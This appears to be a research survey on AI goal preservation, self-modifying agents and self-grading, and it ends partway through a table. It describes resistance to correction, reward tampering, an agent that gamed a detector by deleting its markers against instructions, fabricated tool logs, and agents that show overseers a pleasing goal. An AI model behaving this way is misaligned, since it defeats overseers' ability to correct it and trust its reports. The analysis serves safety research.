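| Agent | Utility function used to score future games | Who it assumes will choose the moves | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching |
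|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force when each game takes place | Its present policy | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its present policy | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | The present one | The policy it will have after the change | 60 | About 1 |

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with *u*<sub>t+1</sub>, the function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues prove that always choosing "return 1" is an optimal policy for it, worth 1/(1 − γ), the highest value possible. This holds even if the agent foresees that it will play badly, because the new function returns 1 even for a lost game. The theorem doesn't settle whether, after the switch, the agent would care only about staying in operation to keep collecting points or wouldn't care if someone turned it off.

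The ignorant agent scores the future with its present function, but it assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its moves. Everitt and colleagues prove that two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent have the same value for it, so it has no reason to send the command or to avoid it. The danger is that it could accidentally damage its own program while expecting to play as well as before.

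The realistic agent also judges outcomes by its current utility function, but it correctly predicts how it will act after a change to itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts with an optimal policy, its choices under every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function.

To prove this, suppose the agent considers switching to a policy that would perform worse than its original one after some observation. It assigns every observation a nonzero probability, so the switch would lower its expected score under the original function. An agent that maximises that score won't switch. Any policy it adopts is therefore also optimal under the original function, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

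The theorem still allows harmless changes, such as code that finds the same moves faster. Bill Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal policy doesn't modify itself. Everitt and colleagues prove the stronger result that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes, if any, however the agent chooses between options of equal value. Their result is more useful for safety because a designer can't control which of several optimal policies an agent will have.

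### What the realistic agent still gets wrong

Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", since these agents by definition maximise the original utility function using correct predictions. The theorem shows which way of calculating value leads to goal preservation. Intelligence alone isn't enough, because a very capable agent with the hedonistic calculation would give up its goal as soon as it could.

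A realistic agent is also hard to correct. If its designers wrote the wrong utility function and try to replace it, the agent will resist, because it rates the new function as poorly as "return 1". If they built it to refine its utility function as it learns what they want, it may turn the learning off. It may also remove the random experiments that many learning agents need to discover better strategies, because each experiment lowers its expected number of wins.

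The theorem doesn't cover what the agent observes, either. An agent that rewards itself for wins reported by the chess program might, without changing its utility function, alter that program to report wins that never happened. Omohundro describes a similar case in which a chess robot counts its wins in a memory register. If the robot's goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can stop playing and increase the number directly, but a false count has no value to a robot whose goal is to win actual games.

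Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, conclude that an agent of this kind never changed its goal and that its designers were mistaken about what the goal was. On this reading, goal preservation makes the mistake harder to correct, because an agent whose goal is a large number in a register will defend that goal as firmly as it would any other.

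### Agents that do not look ahead

Omohundro's third premise requires an agent to predict the effects of its actions. Many learning agents don't do this. Q-learning and SARSA, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, store an estimate of how good each action is in each situation and adjust it based on the result. Everitt and colleagues point out that neither algorithm modifies its policy in their sense, because each follows a fixed procedure while its estimates change.

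Suppose a learner of this kind sends the `setAgentUtility` command by chance. If its learning procedure takes rewards from the function that the command sets, every later action earns 1, so good and bad moves look equally successful and the agent gradually loses its skill at chess. If the procedure takes rewards directly from the chess program, the command has no effect. The agent does not weigh one goal against another in either case, so the goal-preservation argument does not apply.

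Such agents can still learn to avoid some changes. For example, a command might make the agent play random moves half the time. Q-learning estimates an action's value as if the best known action will follow, so it doesn't account for the random moves, much like the ignorant agent. SARSA uses the action that actually follows, so its estimate of the command's value falls when the random moves lose games. But SARSA has to experience the change before it can learn to avoid it, and then has to recover, so it can't learn to avoid a permanent change of goal this way.

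### When others can see the goal

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the environment doesn't respond to the agent's choice of utility function. Suppose instead that the organiser of a chess tournament reads each agent's code and admits only those that value fair play as well as winning. An agent that values only winning would play no games. If it changed its goal to include fair play, it would play 100 games and win 55. The change is worth 55 by its current utility function and refusing is worth 0, so a realistic agent changes its goal.

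In his talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with an exception of this kind: an agent may change itself to value revenge even when revenge leaves it worse off, and show this to its opponents to deter attacks. Omohundro lists two others. An agent might have a peculiar goal that refers to its own utility function, such as wanting that function to equal zero. And an agent whose utility function takes up a lot of memory might delete a part it expects never to need.

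Miller and colleagues examine when an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities rather than one specialised skill, would change its own goal for strategic reasons. They expect that, in most cases, it would do so only if three conditions hold: the change serves its old goal, the AGI cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goal.

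Promises give the simplest case. Suppose the AGI wants Alice's help and promises her a reward for it. Her help would raise its utility by 10, and giving her the reward would lower it by 3. Once she has helped, the AGI gains nothing by keeping its promise. Alice foresees this and refuses to help. If the AGI visibly changes its utility function to include a penalty of 5 for breaking its word, it would lose more by breaking the promise than by keeping it, so Alice can trust it. By its old utility function, the AGI ends up with 7 instead of 0.

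Complete honesty can be a bad choice, though. Miller and colleagues describe an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the surrounding fields if unsure. Suppose the AGI loses 10 points if the castle is destroyed and 2 if the fields are raided. If everyone knows that the AGI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its reports and always raids, so the AGI loses 2. If the AGI can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. The AGI then loses 10 half the time, an average of 5.

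A reader commenting on Häggström (2020), a blog post about the paper, suggests that the AGI could get round this by using a random device that everyone can see to decide when to stay silent about a strong castle. Suppose it stays silent in half of those cases and always when the castle is weak. Silence then leaves a one-in-three chance that the castle is strong. If that is enough to make the attacker raid rather than destroy, the AGI loses 2 in three-quarters of cases, or 1.5 on average. That is a smaller loss than with either lying or plain honesty, so the most useful change of goal may be a narrow one.

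Stranger changes can also pass the test. An AGI that wants as many paperclips as possible might expect to have enemies in the future. If it visibly acquires a horror of green paperclips, its enemies may make them to hurt it, which would serve its original goal of having more paperclips.

A series of such changes can destroy the original goal. In another of the paper's cases, the paperclip maximiser forms an alliance with an AGI that wants thumbtacks, and both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to each. They then meet a more powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip, so both agree. The paperclip maximiser now wants to eliminate paperclips, although it approved each change using the goal it had at the time.

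It could have prevented this by adding, along with the first change, a strong aversion to any later change that would set back its original goal. But allies may trust it less if its old goal can still block changes to the new one. Allies also have to consider that the first change may be a trick, because an AGI gains more by appearing to change its goal than by changing it. Miller and colleagues therefore expect AGIs to work to make their changes believable and to guard against hidden code that would restore an earlier goal.

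They also imagine an extreme case in which many AGIs with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive and can't agree to limit the competition. Each gains a little by giving more weight to goals that win over other agents and less to its original goal. Any AGI that refuses to do this dies out, and the survivors may converge on nearly the same utility function. In this case, the original goal no longer constrains the new one, and the AGIs' choices increasingly follow survival, an external criterion that none of them set.

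The tournament, the promise and the alliance are all consistent with the rule that an agent uses its current goal to evaluate a replacement. They conflict only with the prediction that the agent will always keep its current goal.

### Agents that make mistakes

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent chooses perfectly and knows what each change to itself will do, but real agents have to estimate. Suppose the chess agent considers replacing "win games" with "capture as many pieces as possible", which it expects will help it play more aggressively. It judges the change by how many games the new version would win, estimates 62, and makes the change. The new version wins only 45 because it gives up good positions to take pawns, and winning is no longer its goal.

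An agent that considers many edits and takes the one with the highest estimated value is more likely to change its goal without noticing, because it tends to pick edits whose value it has overestimated. Small risks also add up. If each edit independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the goal unnoticed, an agent that makes a thousand edits has about a 63% chance of at least one such change.

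Omohundro expects agents to see this danger and to study themselves carefully before making changes. That gives them a motive to preserve their goals but doesn't ensure that they succeed. An agent can reduce the risk by demanding stronger evidence for each edit, but it will then reject more edits that would have helped. The Gödel machine is the limiting case because it accepts only proved improvements. If its axioms are true, it makes no mistakes of this kind, but it may never find an improvement that it can prove.

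### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent's goal comes partly from the written instructions in its scaffold and partly from habits the model acquired in training, not from an explicit utility function. To apply any of these results, one first has to identify the agent's current goal, and the written instructions can be misleading.

Suppose `agent.py` contains the line "write clear code that people can maintain", while the edit routine prompts the model for changes that will raise the score from `score.py`. The model proposes "pass the tests by any means", predicts a higher score, and replaces the line. This is a bad change by the standard of the old instruction, but the agent chose it to raise the score, which was its goal both before and after the edit. The old line was only a means to that goal, so the agent didn't give up its goal by replacing it.

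The three ways of valuing a change correspond to different prompts that an edit routine might give the model. A prompt to judge how well the next version will satisfy its own instructions invites the hedonistic answer, because instructions that require nothing are the easiest to satisfy. A prompt to judge how well the next version will satisfy the present instructions invites the realistic answer. If the routine never prompts the model to evaluate changes to the instructions, the system is in the same position as the ignorant agent. For example, a routine that shortens the instructions to save space might drop the line "never delete a user's files" without any part of the system considering whether that matters.

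For language models, Omohundro's premise that an agent judges changes by its present goal is more doubtful than his premise that it can predict their effects. Prediction is probably not the main problem, because a model can describe what a version with different instructions would do. But a model's apparent goal can shift with its prompt. It might reject an edit that the prompt calls a change of purpose and accept the same edit when the prompt calls it a tidier wording. If the model's ranking changes with the description, "the current utility function" doesn't refer to one definite function.

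Omohundro would expect self-improvement to remove such inconsistencies, since they waste resources. But in a loop that keeps only higher-scoring versions, an inconsistency can last as long as it doesn't lower the score.

The strategic exception fits language-model agents better in one respect. Developers can read an agent's written instructions, and they may keep or discard a version based on what it appears to want. The reasoning of Miller and colleagues implies that an agent that plans ahead and wants to survive this selection has a reason to write the goal that developers like to see. Habits in the model's weights are much harder to read, so the agent could change the written goal while continuing to act on a different one.

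A designer therefore can't predict from the theorems how a particular language-model agent will treat its own goal, but can test it. For example, the designer can offer the edit routine a rewrite that raises the score but removes an instruction the agent is supposed to value, then repeat the offer in several wordings. An agent that protects its goal should refuse every time.

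## Systems that can rewrite everything except the test

Most designers of self-improving systems keep the test out of the agent's reach and let the agent rewrite almost everything else, rather than relying on it to protect its goal. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known system of this kind, one of the successors to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine that accept test results in place of proofs.

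### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024), a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. The model's weights never change, so all the improvement happens in the scaffold. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
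2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of the parent's benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature, written up as a task for a programmer.
3. The parent carries out that task on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on benchmark tasks. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

Unlike the runner in the ten-task example, this system keeps a child that scores worse than its parent. The score matters at the first step, because it affects each agent's chance of becoming a parent. If an agent solves a share *α* of its tasks and already has *n* working children, the system gives it the weight

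*w* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−10(*α* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *n*)

and picks parents at random in proportion to their weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of an untried agent that solves only a fifth of its tasks.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. The researchers also ran versions of the system with one component removed or simplified.

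| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive accounts for much of the gain. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, so a rule that kept only higher-scoring agents would have deleted them. The agents' useful edits were ordinary engineering. They learned to replace specific text instead of overwriting a whole file, and to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

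These scores come from tasks that also guided the search, so they probably overstate the improvement. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points instead of 24. The SWE-bench figure has no such check because it comes from at most 200 tasks that the search used. Testing each run's best agent on the other benchmark gives better evidence. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The best agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the starting agent. Neither run used the other benchmark, so at least some of the improvement was general.

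The system can't edit the benchmark, the archive's rules or the formula for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say they kept the archive's rules and the formula fixed to save computing power, because a single SWE-bench run already took about two weeks. They add that this part of the system is also code, so a coding agent could in principle rewrite it.

### A perfect score from deleting the markers

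In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without calling any tool. In one case it wrote results showing six tests passing, though it had never run them. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which took part in the work, adds that a fake log like this stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code as tested.

Zhang and colleagues tried to get the system to fix this itself. They ran it for 150 rounds and scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, an agent earned one point if it avoided invented tool use and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model, so a perfect average was 2.0.

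To detect made-up tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers into its record whenever a tool actually ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call instead of making one.

Agent 96 in the archive scored 1.67 without tampering with the detector. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use and tried measures such as deleting invented results from the model's text. Agent 114 scored 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers that the detector looked for, although its instructions told it not to change them. The detector therefore reported no invented results, even though the agent had not solved the problem.

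The agent could not alter the detector, the scoring formula or the three tasks, and it could not read the detector while modifying itself. But the code that wrote the markers was in `coding_agent.py`, the agent's own main file, and only an instruction protected it. The agent therefore tampered with the evaluator's input rather than the evaluator itself, much like an agent that slows the clock on its own machine.

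Zhang and colleagues found that agents exploited the score more often when they could read the detector. Hiding the detector therefore helped, but it didn't protect the detector's input. A safer design would have an outside program record the tool calls.

It is less clear that the agent meant to cheat. A comment in the edit describes the change as a move to a "structured format", and an agent that can't read the detector may not know what the markers are for. But it ignored a direct instruction to leave them alone. The system would have given the same perfect score either way, so a loop like this can reward tampering even if no agent intends it. People discovered the change because, as Sakana AI explains, the archive keeps a full history of every agent's modifications.

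### Making the modification procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite the agent that carries out modifications, but not the coding-specific prompt that o1 uses to decide what to modify. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the system improves at self-improvement only because its test and its self-modification both require coding. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, wouldn't make an agent better at rewriting its own program.

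The model advising on the agents' redesign also received SWE-bench's private tests and their results in its prompt. It was told to suggest general improvements, not fixes for a particular project, and the agents could not see the tests while solving tasks. But information about the tests could still reach the agents' code through the model's advice, even though the test was locked. This is another reason to put more weight on the results from swapping benchmarks.

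A hyperagent combines two agents in one program. The task agent solves problems, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. The meta agent is initially told just to modify any part of the code. It can consult earlier evaluation results and the number of rounds left. The full system, DGM-Hyperagents, keeps the earlier machine's archive and divides its parts as follows.

| The system can edit | Fixed from outside |
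|---|---|
| The prompts of both agents | The evaluator |
| Tools, and the code that reads the model's answers | The task data |
| Memory and logging | The underlying language model |
| Error handling and the order of steps | The number of rounds and the time limit for each |
| The number and arrangement of calls to the model | The choice of parents, except in one experiment |

These systems can also edit their logging, as agent 114 could when it deleted the markers. But these evaluators score a final result, such as a decision to accept or reject a paper, so altering a log wouldn't raise the score by itself.

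Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for keeping the right-hand column fixed: to ensure safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation and to keep runs comparable. The third reason would apply even if no agent gamed the evaluation.

They argue that every real system has some fixed boundary, but they suggest moving this one outward to include the search process, the evaluation and eventually the hardware. The Red Queen Gödel Machine already does part of this by searching over its own evaluators. But if gaming is a good reason to lock the evaluator now, it would be a stronger reason with a more capable agent.

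### What the hyperagents learned

In the paper-review task, an agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the robot task, it writes a reward function to train a simulated robot. Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times, with 100 rounds and both tasks in each run. The table gives median scores on held-out tests, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

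| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| The same, with its prompt adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

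The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement in judgement. The starting agent scored zero because the evaluator couldn't parse its answers. An agent that accepts nearly every paper gets about half of them right, so the improvement in judgement is closer to 20 points than to 70.

An existing hand-designed reviewer scored 0.630, which falls inside the hyperagents' interval. The difference between the hyperagents and the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant either. The result is still useful because the hyperagents did about as well as the hand-adapted system without anyone rewriting a prompt for them.

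The hyperagents also built tools for judging their own progress. In one run, the meta agent's notes favored version 64, which was 61% accurate but more balanced, over version 55, which was the most accurate reviewer at 63% but "too harsh". When version 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, the meta agent set a new target that included rejecting 55–65% of papers.

Nobody had asked for a particular rejection rate, and the evaluator measured only accuracy. The agent had changed how it measured progress, but the external criterion still determined each version's chance of becoming a parent. If the new target had lowered accuracy, versions that pursued it would have had fewer descendants.

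Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta agents had learned anything general by moving them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent, gave it 50 rounds to improve a task agent and measured the gain on a held-out test. Meta agents from the hyperagent runs, transferred together with their task agents, had a median gain of 0.630 (0.540–0.630). The starting meta agent gained 0.0 (0.0–0.130), and agents from the hand-adapted machine gained 0.0 (0.0–0.010).

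The benefit came from the modification procedure. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620 (0.550–0.660), while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100 (0.0–0.560). This is better evidence than most studies offer that the procedure itself had improved, because the meta agents had the same number of rounds and, in the meta-only comparison, started with the same task agent.

As in paper review, however, the task agents initially scored zero because of their answer format, so part of the transferred skill was getting a new task to run at all. The advantage also shrank over time. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, the transferred hyperagents scored 0.640 (0.550–0.720) and those that started from scratch scored 0.610 (0.510–0.680), not a significant difference.

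### Letting the system choose its parents

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let the agents rewrite the rule for selecting parents, which initially picked them at random. The latest agent in the archive chose the next parents, but the evaluator stayed fixed.

| How the system chose parents | Average test score on both tasks |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| By a rule the agents could edit | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
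| By the designers' formula | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, so the experiment shows that the arrangement can work but not that it helps. In every run, the agents soon reinvented a standard method for balancing high scores against little-explored options. Later versions of the rule also gave bonuses to agents that were unusual or recent.

With those bonuses, an agent could gain descendants by being new or different as well as by solving more tasks. The same ability to edit the rules would let an agent write one that favoured its own descendants. But the system couldn't alter the scores, which the experimenters used to pick the final agent from each run. The agents therefore controlled which lines the search explored, but not which result counted as best.

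### Writing the reward but not the score

The robot task is a small version of the whole problem, because the agent defines success for the robot but not for itself. The agent receives a written description of a goal and can write any reward function in Python. A simulated four-legged robot trains on that reward, and a separate fixed measure, which the agent can't change, scores what the robot does.

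During the search, the goal was for the robot to walk forward at a set speed. In the final test, the agents had to write a reward for a goal they had not practiced, raising the robot's torso as high as possible.

If the reward equals the measure, the robot earns more when its torso is higher. A robot trained this way stands as tall as it can and stays there, scoring 0.348. Jumping would take it higher, but it has to crouch first. Suppose the torso is at 35 centimetres when the robot stands, 20 when it crouches and 60 in a good jump. In its first attempts to jump, the robot would crouch but barely leave the ground, so it would earn less than by standing still, and training would discourage these attempts before it learned to jump.

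The hyperagents' rewards almost always led to jumping, and the robots scored 0.372 (0.355–0.436). The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often wrote rewards that left the robot standing instead of jumping, and its median score matched that of the obvious reward.

The improvement is modest, about 7%, and comes from one robot and one test goal. But the whole interval lies above 0.348, and the robots' behaviour was visibly different. The best signal to learn from differed from the measure of success, so a designer who allowed only that measure as a reward would have prevented the improvement.

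The agent did better because it could redefine the robot's reward, so a rule that forbids an agent to redefine any measure of success is too broad. But the experimenters could tell that it did better only because the height measurement stayed outside the agent's control. A robot's total under its own reward function is little evidence of improvement, because the agent could double every total by multiplying the function by two.

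### Different values under the same score

The robot experiment varied the reward a robot learned from. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) instead varied what the coding agent was told to care about and kept the scoring the same.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 5 and repeatedly improved a program, called a solver, for one of six tasks, which included packing circles into a square, playing the tile game 2048 and matching product records. Each run had 15 sessions of up to half an hour. The agent had no memory between sessions except its saved files, which contained the solver and the agent's tools and notes.

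At the start of every session, the agent read an instruction file containing a short statement of values, and it had to choose the one change that would "most advance" them. Liang and colleagues based the statements on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges values in opposing groups. They tested four statements, along with a placebo of similar length and a control that told the agent it had no inherent values. They ran each condition ten times on each task, for a total of 360 runs.

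The agent could use a practice scorer but was forbidden to change it. The framework restored the values and the safety rules before each session. After the run, a separate program scored every saved solver on held-out data. Unlike the usual improvement loop, this design had no runner that discarded low-scoring versions. Each session continued from whatever the agent had last saved, so an unhelpful value could affect all 15 sessions.

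The table compares final scores across all six tasks with those of the no-values control. The effect size is the chance that a run with the values scores higher than a control run, minus the chance of the reverse. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference in average score at least this large if the values had no effect.

| Values | What the statement favours | Effect size | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
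| Openness to change | Bold rewrites and several approaches at once; nothing is ever finished | +0.38 | below 0.001 |
| Conservation | Small, well-tested steps; a solved problem is done | −0.27 | 0.003 |
| Self-enhancement | Raising the measured score and beating the standing record | +0.08 | 0.653 |
| Self-transcendence | Code that others can follow; fair use of shared machines | −0.16 | 0.043 |
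| Placebo | Late-afternoon light, birdsong and the weather | −0.06 | 0.355 |

The agents with openness values did best, although they were told to value "transformation itself". The agents with self-enhancement values were told to raise the score, but they did no better than agents with no values. As with the robot, aiming directly at the measure was not the most effective way to raise it.

The pattern varied by task. In 2048, openness gave no advantage, self-enhancement had the highest average, and the placebo scored significantly below the control. The placebo is irrelevant text, so it shouldn't affect scores. But with 30 comparisons, each between one statement and the control on one task, one or two would fall below *p* = 0.05 by chance, so the combined results are more reliable.

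The clearest contrast came from a programming-contest problem in the ALE-Bench collection. The solver must draw a closed shape on a map to enclose as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. All ten openness runs beat all ten conservation runs. The solvers written by the conservation agents all kept a method that treats the map as columns, while those written by the openness agents had all switched to a more flexible search.

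On each of the six tasks, openness produced longer and more complex code on average than the control. On the two tasks where Liang and colleagues had language models rate the code, the models rated the openness code harder to maintain, on average, than the conservation code. The score didn't measure length or ease of maintenance, so both depended on the agent's values.

The effect depended on how much freedom the agent had and on the model. In a version of 2048 where agents could adjust settings but not replace the main search program, average scores for the different conditions were much closer together. On the fishing problem, the openness condition still outscored the conservation condition with the cheaper Claude Sonnet, 478,869 points to 393,062, but the two were about equal with the weaker Claude Haiku.

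When Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness statement as a set of strict rules, the average fell from 571,927 to 559,659. The new version was also longer, so the drop may not be due to the rules alone.

### When agents revise their own values

In another experiment on the fishing problem, agents could edit their statement of values in every session and carry the changes forward. The safety rules, the task and the scoring stayed the same. Liang and colleagues again ran each condition ten times.

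| Starting values | Average score, fixed values | Average score, editable values | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 | 0.009 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 | 0.154 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 | 0.803 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 542,313 | 0.497 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 | 0.533 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 | 0.045 |

The best-scoring values did worse and the worst-scoring did better, which narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest averages from about 60,000 points to 20,000. Openness no longer did significantly better than the control. The evidence for the fall in openness is fairly strong, but the rise in conservation is less certain because a *p*-value of 0.045 is weak evidence when it is one of six comparisons.

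In a preliminary reading, most of the edited statements had grown to several times their original length and become specific to the task. For example, an agent that began with a general preference for bold changes ended up with something closer to working notes on a fishing puzzle. Agents that face the same task and the same practice scorer will probably write similar notes, which would explain why their results converged. Liang and colleagues did not test whether the revised values would help on any other task.

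They conclude that people still need to oversee the design of values. The openness result supports this, since agents that started with good values did worse once they could edit them. The conservation result is evidence against it, since those agents improved on the values people had written. Across all six conditions, the average score barely changed, from about 548,000 to 546,000. The freedom to revise values therefore reduced the designers' influence, whether helpful or harmful, without making the agents more successful overall.

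These agents also behaved differently from the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, which keeps its present goal. The conservation statement described the agent's objective as fixed and included the instruction to "never redirect it". Scores from those runs still changed once the agents could edit the statement, so this wording apparently did little to protect the original values. In the runs with fixed values, the framework protected them by restoring the original text before every session.

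## What happens when a system grades itself

All of these agents could rewrite large parts of themselves, but a separate program produced their final scores. EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program from the early 1980s, also kept its own scores, rating each of its problem-solving rules by how useful it had been.

Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of self-improving AI, describes a rule that had made no important discovery but added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made one. Its score soon came close to the maximum. The rule could edit the list that the scoring formula relied on, so it could raise its score without changing the formula. Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine similarly raised its score by no longer writing the markers that a detector looked for.

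EURISKO also faced a test that its rules couldn't edit. It designed fleets for a space-battle game, simulated battles and adjusted its strategy after defeats. It won the national championship in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the game's rules. A rule could raise its score inside the program by taking credit for other rules' discoveries, but this couldn't help a fleet win a battle.

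### Four tests of independence

An evaluation is independent of a system if the verdict depends on the work that the system submits and on nothing else about the system. There are four questions to ask of any evaluator:

1. Write access: can the system edit the evaluator, or any record, clock or file that the evaluator relies on?
2. Influence: can the system sway the verdict through what it tells or shows the evaluator, without editing anything?
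3. Shared errors: does the evaluator tend to make the same mistakes as the system?
4. Authority: who can replace or overrule the evaluator, and can the system do so itself?

An evaluator can pass one of these tests and fail another. The table shows the results for five ways of grading the coding agent from the ten-task example. A pass means the evaluator is independent in that respect.

| Evaluator | Write access | Influence | Shared errors | Authority |
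|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer's tests, in a file that the agent can edit | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A locked copy of the agent's own model, which reads the code and its comments | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| The programmer, who reads the agent's summary of its work | Passes | Fails | Mostly passes | Passes |
| Tests that the agent wrote and the programmer then locked | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
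| The programmer's locked tests, any of which the agent may declare out of date | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Chen, Zhu and Zheng make a related distinction between an evaluation's tasks and its grader. If the grader that guided the search also scores the final test, the result can overstate the improvement, even if the loop never used the test's tasks.

Independence doesn't make an evaluator accurate. In one robotics study, a loop accepted a new skill only after it had passed replays, trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. After 123 rounds, the robot had never completed the target task. The evaluator used a spherical boundary to decide whether the robot had reached its target, and the agent learned to stop on the surface of the sphere. The evaluator's definition of reaching the target was wrong, even though nobody had tampered with the evaluator or given it false information.

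### The model as its own judge

Most current work on self-grading builds on self-rewarding language models, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024. Developers often train a model on people's comparisons of its answers, but these are slow and expensive to collect. A self-rewarding model makes these comparisons itself. It writes several answers to a question, scores them, and trains on the scores to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then writes and scores the next batch. Researchers hope the model will get better at judging as it gets better at answering, so that a fixed judge's ability no longer limits progress.

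Later findings were mixed. Toby Simonds and colleagues reported in 2025 that models could improve using rewards they assigned themselves, without reference answers. A method called Meta-Rewarding also has the model judge its own judgments. According to Huxiu, the model gradually drifted towards high scores when doing this.

One known weakness of self-grading is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour work like its own. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) review evidence that language models can recognise their own writing, and that the models that recognise it best also tend to prefer it most. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite research finding that the preference persists even when the judge is given an objective marking scheme.

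Self-grading is still common. In 20 of the 90 studies in their census, the system's own judgment helps guide the loop. The count rises to 34 including studies that use another model as judge.

### More convincing mistakes

If a model trains on its own verdicts, its answers may become more correct or only more acceptable to the judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the difference using a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model and grade-school math problems.

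In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training then pushed it towards the answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected. Zhou kept a separate set of 1,319 test questions and never showed their correct answers to the model or the judge.

After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on the test questions had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers had stayed at about 0.20. The result was similar in all three runs.

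The wrong answers had become more convincing during training, so a more lenient judge was not the only reason more of them passed. On a smaller set of questions, Zhou had the original judge mark answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones. The later wrong answers weren't any longer, so padding doesn't explain the increase.

Zhou also repeated the training with a reward for matching the correct answer and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by three points, and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy barely changed. The self-assigned reward therefore caused the inflated pass rate.

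A short formula gives the limit of the problem. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The pass rate is then

*p* = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

A self-grading system can overstate its accuracy by at most 1 − *a*, where *a* is its true accuracy. It reaches this limit if its judge accepts every answer. The limit falls from 0.80 at an accuracy of 0.20 to 0.05 at an accuracy of 0.95. Zhou measured a gap of 0.74 at the lower accuracy.

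Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, its accuracy started at 76% to 88%, and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. The dramatic figures therefore apply to problems that a model mostly gets wrong, which are also the problems where it has the most room to improve.

The effect doesn't appear every time. Zhou ran the same process five times with Google's Gemma 3, and in three of those runs the pass rate rose without a matching rise in accuracy.

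### Judges from other companies

An obvious remedy is to use a judge from a different model family. Zhou gave the same Qwen3 answers to several other judges that were not used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
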